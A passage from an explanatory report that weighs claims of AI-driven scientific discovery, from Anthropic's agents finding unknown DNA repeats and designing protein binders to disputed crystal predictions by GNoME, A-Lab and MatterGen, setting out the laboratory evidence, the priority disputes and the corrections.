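However, someone has to notice a system before anyone can work out its function. An expert already looking at the right stretch of DNA may notice it easily, but the agents first had to find that stretch among about 200,000 groups of enzymes. *Biologists Push Back* reports that the MIT Technology Review article accepted this as legitimate scientific work and a notable achievement for a general-purpose model. *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (Zhang Mengran, 2026), a report for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, says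 that searches like this could reduce weeks or months of expert analysis to hours.

Outside experts quoted by Recul mostly took a position between the two. Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing". Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota considered the results preliminary because they don't demonstrate gene editing or explain the mechanism. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought it was a real change that an agent had used its own judgement about what mattered in the data, but he added that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

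For now, ART adds a little to general knowledge. Now that the pattern has been found in a database, other biologists can look up the repeats and design experiments around them, but they cannot yet use them to explain how a phage behaves or to build a tool.

### Mario Rodríguez Mestre's claim

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that the pattern was new. He had described the same systems in unpublished drafts of his doctoral dissertation, and told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding". Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that the researchers say they had been studying these structures since 2022.

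Mestre had also used Claude heavily in his research. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said his team had been sharing its work with the model, and he wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denies this, but Mestre has stopped using Claude.

He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he cannot prove that it did. According to Recul's summary of his comments to CNN, he thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

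This milder explanation could be true even if no private draft ever reached the model. Anthropic's scientists chose the family of enzymes, the database and the tools. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and he described such AI systems as "really good at grunt work" when experts direct them. Reverse transcriptases were also a promising place to look, because biologists already knew that in bacteria these enzymes often work with a partner protein and with RNA made from nearby DNA.

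Once the search had started, though, the agents seem to have found the repeats themselves. Yoon and colleagues report that, in the session records, Claude examined the DNA directly and recognised the unusual repeats. They also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence of how the agent noticed the pattern, but weaker evidence of why it was looking there. A model that had learned from Mestre's drafts might focus on the right enzyme without mentioning the drafts.

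Harrington's criticism makes copying less likely, because if anyone who looks at the right DNA can easily spot such a pattern, two teams searching the same kind of public data could well find it separately. The same criticism would apply to Mestre's finding, unless his unpublished work also explains what the system does.

The dispute resembles the one over Buckmaster's Codex drafts, and similar records could help settle it. Mestre's dated drafts could show whether he described the partner gene and the repeats before Anthropic's run. Anthropic could say when Mythos 5 finished training and whether its training data included any of his conversations. Researchers could also give the same brief to another company's model that finished training before 23 September. If that model found ART, the result would show that an AI system can do so without Mestre's chats, but a failure might only mean that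 the model is worse than Mythos 5.

As of mid-October, according to Recul, nobody outside could compare the two bodies of work. If Mestre's drafts do contain the same finding, he has priority, although Anthropic published first. Scientists usually credit whoever publishes first, partly because others cannot use a result that is kept private.

### What a match with unpublished work proves

A match with human work can be good evidence that an AI system's answer is correct, but the evidence is only as strong as that work. The Imperial team had tested its mechanism in the laboratory, so its experiments also supported the co-scientist's matching first hypothesis. A match with Mestre's drafts would establish much less. Anyone can confirm that the repeats exist by looking at the DNA, but that doesn't show what they do.

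A match can also be evidence of ability. An AI model cannot recall an answer that never appeared in its training data, so unpublished findings are a better test than old exam questions. How much better depends on how easy the answer was to guess. Suppose there were ten equally plausible explanations for the spread of cf-PICIs, and a system with real insight would always put the right one first. A system choosing at random would do so 10% of the time, so a correct answer would be ten times as likely from the system with insight. But if the 2023 paper made tails such an obvious candidate that even a poor system would pick them half the time, a correct answer would be only twice as likely from the system with insight.

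For the same reason, one match is little evidence of how often a system succeeds. A better test would use unpublished results from many laboratories and report failures as well as successes. Someone who did not know the answer would write each prompt. The organisers would also have to keep the results out of the AI system's reach, and Mestre's case shows how difficult that has become. Many researchers now use these systems to analyse data and write drafts, so an unpublished result may already be on an AI company's servers.

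What the AI added to shared knowledge depends on how much sooner people learned something because of it, which neither kind of evidence measures. The Imperial team already had its answer and was going to publish, so the co-scientist's version brought the public almost nothing new. The team might have reached the right hypothesis years earlier if it had used the same system at the start of the project, but it would still have had to do the experiments. Anthropic's announcement may have made ART public sooner than Mestre's dissertation would have, but how much sooner depends on when he was going to publish.

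When two human teams make the same discovery, the second also adds little beyond confirmation, but nobody concludes that it can't make discoveries. For knowledge collapse, the agents' ability to make discoveries matters more than these two matches alone would suggest. If nobody in Copenhagen had been studying these enzymes, the agents' search would have produced the same report, and it would have been the only one. It would still have depended on the people who sequenced the DNA in the database and identified the enzyme beside the repeats.

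## Proteins predicted and designed by AI, then tested in the laboratory

Biologists can look up the repeats that Anthropic's agents noticed, but they don't yet know what the repeats do. AI work on proteins has gone further, because laboratories have tested its results on real molecules.

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of existing proteins, which people already knew how to measure. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude used other AI tools to design proteins that had never existed. Predicting a protein's shape and designing a new protein are both different from explaining a mechanism, such as how a disease works.

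### What AlphaFold learned from people and what it added

A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but measuring a shape can take years and cost $100,000 or more. Researchers have measured and published about 130,000 distinct structures since the 1970s, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). That is less than 0.1% of the proteins whose amino acid order is known.

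Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2, the version most people mean by AlphaFold, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. According to *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026), it learned from measured structures, the sequences of related proteins, and its own high-confidence predictions. Related sequences help because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution. Training AlphaFold2 on its own predictions did not cause model collapse, perhaps because DeepMind kept only the confident ones and used them alongside measured structures.

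A contest called CASP provided a way to check predicted protein structures. Every two years, its organisers ask teams to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet released, so nobody can look up the answers. Until 2016, the winners' average score rarely exceeded 40 out of 100. In 2020, AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90, the level that assessors considered as accurate as an experiment.

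DeepMind put 365,000 predictions in a free database in July 2021 and a year later expanded it to more than 200 million. According to Mohnen and Gans, experiments had previously covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* reports that models based on similar proteins brought coverage to 48%, and AlphaFold raised it to 76%.

The AlphaFold database also goes out of date. Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025) found in *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* that, by June 2025, 631 of the database's 20,504 human entries (3%) conflicted with the latest sequence data.

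### Why critics of the collapse model cite AlphaFold

Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold to dispute the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves describe AI's role in protein design as a well-known case of AI advancing human knowledge. *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, a series of blog posts, also criticizes the collapse model. People in that model make less effort when AI supplies the answers, but structural biologists kept experimenting after AlphaFold arrived.

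Hill and Stein's data support this. They found no noticeable fall in the number of measured structures after 2021, and many researchers used AlphaFold's predictions as templates for interpreting their experiments. Basic research on proteins with no previously measured structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. They found no similar rise in early drug research, but their data leave out much of the work that companies keep private.

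However, the experiments may have become narrower. Mohnen and Gans compared proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. They estimate that AlphaFold raised the number of new structures by 41% for a protein predicted entirely with high confidence, but the increase came from proteins that already had a structure. Structures of previously unsolved proteins did not become more common, and they tended to be of proteins similar to those already solved. Future AI models will be trained on the results of these experiments, so they may have less data from unexplored areas.

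In a more encouraging study, which the blog series summarises, David Ampudia Vicente and George Richardson found that scientists who used AlphaFold worked on more unusual proteins than similar scientists who did not. But people who take up a new tool may already be more adventurous, so Mohnen and Gans's comparison between proteins is probably better evidence of AlphaFold's own effect.

AlphaFold may also be an unusually favourable case. According to the blog series, its predictions come with a reliability score, laboratories can check them, and they are usually a starting point for further experiments. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot how to invest their savings may want only an answer to act on.

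### From a predicted shape to an explanation

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without giving the principles behind it. Zakharova asks in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* whether such a prediction counts as scientific knowledge if nobody can derive it from established principles. For knowledge collapse, the practical question is whether a community can use the prediction, and biologists clearly can.

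Hill and Stein give an example from research on zebrafish fertilisation. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold supplied the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. Pauli's team used this structure to propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer, and then confirmed this with experiments.

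### What Claude designed, and with which tools

A binder is a protein that attaches to a particular target, usually another protein. Many antibody drugs are binders, and pregnancy tests use binders too. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which two of its models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, designed small binders for 16 targets. The technical report is *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026).

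Shanehsazzadeh, who works at Anthropic, chose the targets and wrote a prompt of about 16,000 words. About a third of it was scientific guidance, including the stages of a design project and the names of suitable tools. The rest, which Shanehsazzadeh had refined in test runs, covered how Claude should manage its time, budget and sub-agents. The prompt did not specify where on a target the new protein should attach or what it should look like. Claude also received a collection of papers and the results of earlier design competitions.

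Claude then worked for 24 hours on a single target, or 48 hours on 14 targets at once, with no human input into its design decisions. It installed publicly available tools and combined them in 24 different ways. Programs such as PXDesign and RFdiffusion3 generated possible shapes for a binder, and SolubleMPNN usually chose a sequence of amino acids to fold into that shape. ESMFold2 and Protenix predicted whether the binder and target would fit together. Protenix began as a reproduction of AlphaFold 3, a later version of DeepMind's system.

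Claude supplied much of the judgement that a specialist needs to run these tools. It chose where on each target the designs should attach, how to combine the programs and which 30 designs to submit for each target. It did not work out from first principles how proteins fold, and the prompt already contained a good deal of human expertise.

### What the two laboratories measured

Anthropic paid two companies, Adaptyv Bio in Switzerland and Twist Bioscience in California, to make and test the proteins. Neither company knew which model had produced a design or how Claude had ranked it. Adaptyv fixed each design to a sensor and passed the target over it at increasing concentrations, measuring how much attached and how quickly it came off. Twist made the designs in human cells and ran similar measurements on 1,260 of them. This took less than three weeks, according to Twist Bioscience's *Twist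 independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders*.

Of the 1,440 designs, 120 could not be assessed because their target clumped together and gave no usable measurements. Of the remaining 1,320, 354 (27%) bound their target, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one successful design.

Adaptyv also reports these totals, although its measurements alone identified 336 binders. Anthropic reached 354 by combining both companies' data under a rule written after the results arrived. Writing the rule that late is a weakness in the method, but the rule changes the success rate by less than two percentage points. Two of the 354 binders came from a batch of 30 that Shanehsazzadeh, rather than Claude, selected from Claude's designs.

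Success varied widely between targets. Of the 90 designs for TREM2, a receptor on immune cells, 72 bound to it. None of the 90 designs for the bacterial maltose-binding protein bound to their target. Twelve designs bound to TNFα, an inflammatory protein for which several earlier design projects had failed to produce binders. All twelve came from Opus 4.8, although Anthropic considers Mythos Preview the more capable model overall. Each version of the experiment ran only once per target, so the difference between the models may have been luck.

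### How the designs compare with human work

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) puts the typical success rate in such projects at 10 to 15%. A closer comparison is possible for six targets that had featured in open competitions, because Adaptyv had measured those entries too. These are Shanehsazzadeh's figures:

| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Competition entries that bound |
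|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Nipah virus glycoprotein G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

Adaptyv says that Claude surpassed the success rates of all Adaptyv's competitions, but the differences on EGFR and 15-PGDH could easily be due to chance. The claimed advantage of more than threefold on 15-PGDH is based on only one success for Claude and one in the competition.

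The evidence for RBX1 is stronger. Adaptyv remade the competition's winning protein and tested it alongside Claude's. Binding strength is usually measured by the concentration of target at which half the binder's sites are full, so a lower figure means tighter binding. The figure was 3.9 nanomolar for Claude's best-ranked design and 45 nanomolar for the competition winner.

Anthropic's announcement says that Claude designs binders as well as or better than leading human experts. Shanehsazzadeh is more cautious, noting that no experts attempted the same targets with the same tools and budget. Some competition entrants were not experts, and AI agents also took part in the TREM2 competition. Claude could read the results of four of the six competitions.

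Anthropic included latent GDF-8 and 15-PGDH partly because Claude could not draw on recorded successes against them. Mythos Preview did well on GDF-8, although that test had no control proteins, but it found only one binder for 15-PGDH. Opus 4.8 found no binders for GDF-8. Together, the results are good evidence that Claude can use these tools at an expert level, but not that it can outperform experts who have the same resources.

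### What binding does not establish

A binding signal shows that a protein attaches to its target in the laboratory. The protein may still fail to block or activate the target, or may do nothing useful in a living cell. Shanehsazzadeh tested none of the designs for biological function.

No one measured the structure of a design attached to its target either, so the published images of how they fit together are predictions. There is some reason to trust these images, because earlier binders that passed similar computer checks generally did attach as predicted. There is less evidence that the binders attach only to their targets, because Twist tested for unwanted binding with just one unrelated protein, and for only some of the targets.

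Adaptyv lists six steps in developing a medicine, and binding is the second. A candidate must also be stable and practical to manufacture, have the intended effect in cells, work in more realistic models of human tissue, and prove safe and effective in patients.

### What the laboratory added

Nobody had made these molecules before, and for 98% of the designs, a search of the public archive of protein structures found no closely similar sequence. Much of the method was familiar, however, so this is recombination in the weak sense. The design programs were trained on earlier protein data, and Claude mostly targeted surfaces where natural partners attach, as an expert would.

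The tests also produced information that was not in any text Claude could have read. The designs for binding maltose-binding protein had computer scores almost as high as those for VEGF-A, a protein that promotes the growth of blood vessels. But 54 of the 90 VEGF-A designs bound and none of the maltose-binding protein designs did, a difference that only the experiment could reveal. A model trained on these measurements would learn something about real proteins, unlike the models in the collapse experiments, which learned only from earlier models' output.

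Twist tested whether binders for human proteins also attached to the mouse versions, which would help with animal studies. Only 36% did so when the part of the protein they were predicted to touch was identical in both species, compared with 71% when one or two amino acids differed. This was particularly unexpected because an identical contact area should make attachment most likely. The outcome depended mainly on the target, and the reason is not clear from the experiment.

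Anthropic released the designs and measurements, including the failures. By its count, the two largest public collections contained about 770 binders, so 354 more is a substantial addition. Other laboratories can reuse the data and prompts, but at the time of publication Anthropic was blocking protein design in its most capable public model.

### An AI-designed drug in patients

Rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine, has reached a much later stage of testing than Claude's binders. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs for no known reason. Insilico's AI systems identified the protein TNIK as a target and designed a molecule to block it. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) reported the results of a small trial in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*.

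The trial had 71 patients, and side effect rates were similar in all groups, including placebo, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025). MedPath's *AI-Discovered Drug Rentosertib Shows Promising Phase IIa Results for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that over 12 weeks, forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

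This is evidence of an effect in people, which a binding test cannot provide. It also gives some support to the idea that TNIK contributes to the scarring, although the drug could be working in another way. The groups were small, 12 weeks is short for a long-term disease, and Insilico's chief executive was one of the paper's authors. In *AI Meets IPF*, their own account on Springer Nature Communities, the researchers acknowledged that no drug discovered using AI had yet made it through clinical testing.

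## Predicted crystals and a robot laboratory: disputed claims in materials science

In materials science, one of the largest claims of AI discovery rested mainly on calculations, whereas Anthropic counted a protein design as a success only after a laboratory had made and measured the protein. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals. On the same day, a team based at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported that a robot laboratory called A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Microsoft followed with MatterGen, a model that designs crystals with a chosen property, and made one of the crystals the model designed.

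Chemists have disputed all three claims. They mainly object that many of the "new" crystals are known materials that the software described unrealistically.

### How a computer decides that a crystal is stable

A crystal is a solid whose atoms are arranged in a repeating pattern. Its properties depend on that pattern as well as on its elements, which is why graphite and diamond differ although both are pure carbon.

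Researchers usually predict whether a crystal can exist by estimating its energy with density functional theory (DFT), which approximates how electrons behave in a material. They then compare that energy with the energy of every mixture of other compounds that contains the same atoms in the same proportions. If no mixture has a lower energy, the crystal has no tendency to break up, and researchers call it stable.

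Suppose two known compounds have energies of −2.0 and −3.0 electronvolts per atom. A crystal whose composition lies halfway between them is stable only if its energy is below their average, −2.5. A crystal at −2.6 is stable, while one at −2.45 is unstable by 0.05 electronvolts per atom. On a graph of energy against composition, the stable compounds form a lower boundary called the convex hull. If someone finds another crystal with the same composition and an energy of −2.7, the boundary moves down and the crystal at −2.6 no longer counts as stable.

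A crystal that passes this test may still be hard or impossible to make. The starting powders may react too slowly, or they may first form a different compound that does not turn into the predicted one. The energy estimate may also be wrong. Standard DFT calculations describe a material at absolute zero, but chemists make most of these compounds in hot furnaces, where a different arrangement of atoms may be more stable.

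Stability also does not show that a crystal is new or useful. In Dairaghi's *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (2026), Basita Das, a materials scientist at MIT, says that discovering a material includes working out how to make it, making it and confirming the result.

### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways that GNoME generates candidate crystals. The first replaces some or all of the atoms of one element in a known crystal with atoms of another, which produced more than a billion candidates. The second starts from a chemical formula alone and tries 100 random arrangements of atoms for each promising formula.

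Running DFT on a billion candidates would take far too much computing time. GNoME therefore uses a neural network, first trained on about 69,000 materials, to estimate their energies quickly, and the team ran DFT only on the candidates that looked promising. They added the results to the training data and repeated the cycle for six rounds. The share of candidates made by swapping atoms that DFT confirmed rose from less than 6% at the start to more than 80% by the end.

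GNoME learned partly from candidates it had generated, but DFT calculations supplied the energy of each one, so this differs from the process behind model collapse. GNoME also learned the errors in those calculations, which DFT cannot correct.

All 2.2 million crystals were stable when compared with the materials known before GNoME, but only 381,000 were still stable once the team also compared them with one another. The headline figure therefore includes about 1.8 million crystals that the project's own results had already ruled out as the most stable option. Even so, 381,000 is about eight times the 48,000 stable crystals in earlier databases. Google's announcement, quoted in 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, called the finding "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge".

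The list has some experimental support. GNoME started from databases as they stood in March 2021, and other researchers have independently made 736 of the crystals it predicted. Like the co-scientist's match with the Imperial team, this shows that some of the predictions were right, but those crystals would exist without GNoME. The 736 crystals also do not give a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the others.

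#### What chemists found in the list

Two materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, picked ten entries at random from the 384,870 in the published database of stable crystals and examined them by hand. For all ten, they found a known crystal with a closely matching structure (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*).

The usual difference was that GNoME had given similar elements separate positions. For example, one entry they examined elsewhere in the collection contains terbium and samarium, two metals with the same charge in the crystal and almost the same size. GNoME's version puts each metal in its own set of positions. In a real sample the two would almost certainly mix at random, giving the compound a structure that chemists reported in 1960.

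Ten entries are a small sample. If a quarter of the list had entirely new structures, a random ten would miss all of them about 6% of the time. A known structure can also hold a new combination of elements, and Cheetham and Seshadri were impressed that GNoME had found a compound of gallium, niobium and osmium. But a larger check also raises doubts about the list. A 2025 feature in Nature reports that Johannes Margraf of the University of Bayreuth and colleagues trained a model on measured crystals to recognise compounds whose elements are likely to mix. Its results suggested that the elements would mix in 80 to 84% of the compounds on GNoME's stable list.

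Vitaliy Kurlin's team at the University of Liverpool found 1,224 pairs of identical structures in GNoME's database, according to *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases*. That is a small share of the total, but the team also found that more than 10% of the stable crystals may be near duplicates of existing ones. Critics have called for the GNoME paper's retraction.

Many of the entries could never be practical materials. Cheetham and Seshadri counted 18,138 that contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are radioactive and available only in tiny amounts. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of the longest-lived form of actinium. Another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium, which are also highly radioactive. Together these are about 11% of the list.

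Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of GNoME's lead researchers, accepted in Nature that many of the ordered structures will probably turn out to be disordered. He said the tool was mainly meant to point researchers towards compounds worth investigating. A DeepMind spokesperson cited the crystals that others had made independently, and said GNoME had helped guide the synthesis of several previously unknown compounds containing caesium. The caesium compounds are few, but they are better evidence of what GNoME adds to knowledge than the independently made crystals, because chemists used its predictions to make them.

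### How A-Lab makes and tests a compound

A-Lab was meant to close the gap between predicting a compound and making it. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described it in a paper originally called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*.

People chose the targets. They started with the Materials Project, an open database of known and predicted crystals, and kept predicted compounds that were stable or very nearly stable according to DFT. They excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, along with anything likely to react with air. They then selected 58 of the remaining 146 candidates for which they could easily get the ingredients.

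A-Lab's software searched 33,343 recipes extracted from scientific papers for known materials similar to each target, and proposed up to five sets of starting powders for each. A second model, trained on published heating data, suggested a temperature. This is recombination in the weak sense, much like what a chemist does when first attempting an unfamiliar compound.

Robots then weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and small ceramic balls for nine minutes, and dried the mixture. A robot arm moved it to a furnace, which held it at the chosen temperature for four hours. After the product had cooled, another arm ground it into a fine powder and put it in an X-ray machine for an eight-minute scan.

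The software compared the scan with the patterns it expected from the target and from other compounds of the same elements. If the target made up less than half of the sample, A-Lab tried again with different powders or temperatures. It worked out where the reaction had stalled from the compounds that had formed along the way. For example, its first attempts at a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉, passed through two compounds that left almost no energy to drive the final step. A-Lab found a route through a different compound that left nearly ten times as much energy for that step, and the yield rose by about 70%.

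The team reported that A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 compounds, a success rate of 71%. Dairaghi quotes Das as saying that a chemist might make one or two new materials in five years. At that rate, if all 41 had been new, A-Lab would have done decades of work in less than three weeks.

### How known compounds came to look new

Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues checked A-Lab's results one by one. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), they concluded that none of the lab's products was new.

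The argument depends on how chemists identify a crystal. X-rays scatter from it most strongly at particular angles, which depend on how its atoms are spaced. The resulting graph has a series of peaks characteristic of that crystal. However, a powder containing several crystals produces all their peaks at once, and some overlap. Chemists therefore use a procedure called Rietveld refinement, in which they calculate the pattern that a suspected crystal or mixture would give, then adjust the details to see how closely it can match the measurement.

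In some cases, A-Lab's match was poor. For example, it reported a compound of barium, zirconium, tin and oxygen whose calculated pattern left several measured peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues could account for all the obvious peaks with two of the starting powders and two known compounds. Most likely, the reaction was unfinished and had produced nothing new.

#### Disorder and false novelty

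A more common problem was disorder. In a disordered crystal, two or more elements are distributed at random over the same set of positions, whereas in an ordered crystal each element has its own positions.

A standard DFT calculation has to specify which atom sits where, so the Materials Project lists only ordered crystals. But heat favours random mixing, so the real material is often disordered. The ordered version can look new because no laboratory has reported it. When a laboratory follows the recipe, it makes the disordered version, which chemists may have known about for decades. If the software that analyses the X-ray pattern does not check for disorder, it counts the known material as a successful synthesis of the new one.

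Mg₃NiO₄, a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, shows how chemists can detect the mistake. It was one of two further compounds that the team made by regrinding and reheating A-Lab's samples by hand. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel have separate positions, which would produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had no such peak.

The size of the crystal's repeating unit also fits a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, in which the unit's width changes in proportion to the amount of nickel. The unit is 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. In the sample it was 4.203, about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide's width to nickel oxide's, as expected for three parts magnesium to one part nickel. Chemists have studied these mixtures for many years.

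The test is often less decisive. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so an X-ray pattern can barely distinguish an ordered arrangement of the two from a random one. This ambiguity affected some of the five lead and antimony compounds that A-Lab reported. All five are related to Naples yellow, a pigment whose variants the ancient Egyptians used, and chemists had described their disordered forms in the 1980s.

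Leeman and colleagues argued that in such cases the known material is the better explanation until someone produces evidence for the new one. The rule is sensible, but it means that for some compounds they showed only that the discovery was unproven. They accepted that chemists might still make the ordered versions by another route.

Leeman and colleagues found at least one fault in the analysis of all but one of the products that A-Lab's team had classed as more than half pure. Half had very poor matches, two thirds had no evidence of the predicted ordering, and three were already in the main database of measured crystals. The exception was CaFe₂P₂O₉, the phosphate whose yield A-Lab had improved, though its pattern provisionally matched known materials. Leeman's team had reconstructed the X-ray data from published graphs and did not claim that their matches were definitive.

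### What the correction to the A-Lab paper changed

Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the project, rejected the criticism in Nature. He said A-Lab had made the claimed compounds, without any information on how to synthesise them. He also said researchers normally count a disordered version of a predicted compound as a success.

Nature published an *Author Correction* in January 2026, according to Dairaghi. In it, Szymanski and colleagues accepted that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty. They had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also removed "novel" from the paper's title, which is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

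The official count of successes also fell and is now 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. The team dropped one compound because it had accidentally been in the software's training data. They then reanalysed the X-ray patterns of the other 40 by hand, confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive. Outside reviewers assessed the new analysis.

The correction does more to settle whether the compounds were new than to settle what A-Lab made. Szymanski and colleagues say that each of the 36 patterns can be explained only if the target is present, but they count a disordered form as the target if it has the same overall composition and basic structure. By that standard, a compound that chemists reported in the 1980s can count as a success. The two groups disagree about more than definitions in the cases where Leeman and colleagues saw only a mixture of other known compounds. Measuring the samples with other techniques,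 such as electron microscopy, could help resolve that disagreement.

Like Adam, the yeast robot, A-Lab treated anything missing from its databases as new. The corrected paper acknowledges that chemists had already reported the same composition, or a closely related one, for many of the targets.

People also did more of the work than "autonomous" might suggest. They chose the targets, refilled the powders and dealt with equipment faults. But the system chose the recipes, ran the reactions and selected what to try next with little human input, and Leeman and colleagues called these parts of its work impressive.

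Some of A-Lab's failures were informative as well. Of the 17 targets it clearly failed to make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. Every attempt to make another target, a compound of lanthanum, manganese and oxygen, produced LaMnO₃ instead. Chemists have often made LaMnO₃, but DFT calculations predict that it is highly unstable, which suggests that they were wrong about the target too. The team traced the failure to make YbMoO₄, an ytterbium compound, to poorly chosen settings in the Materials Project's calculations. Other researchers can use such findings to correct their predictions, so A-Lab added to general knowledge even if it made no new material.

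The group later published a new method for reading X-ray patterns that sends ambiguous results to a human expert, Dairaghi reports.

### MatterGen's compound

GNoME produces a list of stable crystals, which people then search for useful ones. MatterGen generates crystals to meet a user's requirements, such as particular elements or a high resistance to compression. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) describes the model as beginning with a random arrangement of atoms and gradually removing the randomness until it reaches a plausible crystal that meets those requirements. The model learned to do this from large collections of DFT calculations.

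Microsoft's researchers tested one design in the laboratory, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen (TaCr₂O₆). MatterGen had predicted a high bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists compression. The measured value was 169 gigapascals. *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (Szymanski and Bartel, 2025) reports that this was within 20% of the prediction.

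The researchers reported that the tantalum and chromium in their sample were disordered, unlike in the design. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026), the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argues that the compound was also not new, comparing it with a disordered oxide first reported in 1971. If one structure is rotated by a quarter turn, the oxygen positions in the two match to within the measurement error. They seem to differ only because the researchers described the structures from different angles.

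The older compound was in the reference data that Microsoft used to check whether MatterGen's designs were new. MatterGen's training data also contained at least three ordered versions of it. The check did not flag the design as a variant of any of them.

MatterGen's design differs from the 1971 compound only in the proportions of the metals. Tantalum accounts for a third of the metal atoms in the design and half of them in the 1971 compound. Juelsholt reanalysed Microsoft's X-ray data and got 43%, which is closer to the old compound than to the design. Microsoft's analysis had assumed that the atoms did not vibrate. That is physically impossible, and assuming it can distort the estimated proportions. Juelsholt's figure is also uncertain, because he did not know the details of the X-ray machine.

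The design was new in the narrow sense that nobody had reported its exact proportions before. But chemists already knew that tantalum and chromium can mix in this structure over a wide range of proportions, so anyone could name many "new" compounds by changing the ratio slightly. A new ratio would be valuable if it performed better, but the known compound resists compression more strongly, at 181 gigapascals.

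The criticism applies to MatterGen's only reported synthesis and doesn't show that all of MatterGen's designs were already known. Among the other public designs, Juelsholt could identify only some iron-based oxides as known compounds. Microsoft's researchers had already warned that those oxides were probably ordered versions of disordered materials. They also noted in *MatterGen* (2023) that a design made of rhenium and iridium resembled an ordered version of a known alloy.

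Szymanski and Bartel compared MatterGen and three other generative models with simpler methods. They found that swapping elements in known compounds was better at producing new stable materials, although many of these closely resembled the originals. The generative models were better at proposing new structural frameworks. This suggests that AI may be most useful for finding unfamiliar arrangements of atoms, although the compound used to test MatterGen had a familiar structure.

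### Smaller claims and more direct tests

Some researchers using AI-guided searches have made more modest claims. Dairaghi describes a 2024 project led by Joseph Montoya of the Toyota Research Institute, whose team used a machine-learning model to screen oxides made of three elements. The screening cost about $2.50 for each compound identified, excluding the initial investment in computing. The team pursued six of the compounds and reported one new crystal, made of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. A group led from Singapore reported two more new oxides in 2025. In both projects, the researchers counted a crystal as a discovery only after they had made it.

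Other laboratories search for better performance, so novelty matters less. In June 2026, NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* announced a laboratory that can search hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions by itself. It looks for faster and more selective ways to make industrial chemicals. A recipe that works better than existing ones is useful even if every ingredient is familiar. Other chemists can test a claimed improvement by following the recipe and measuring what it produces.

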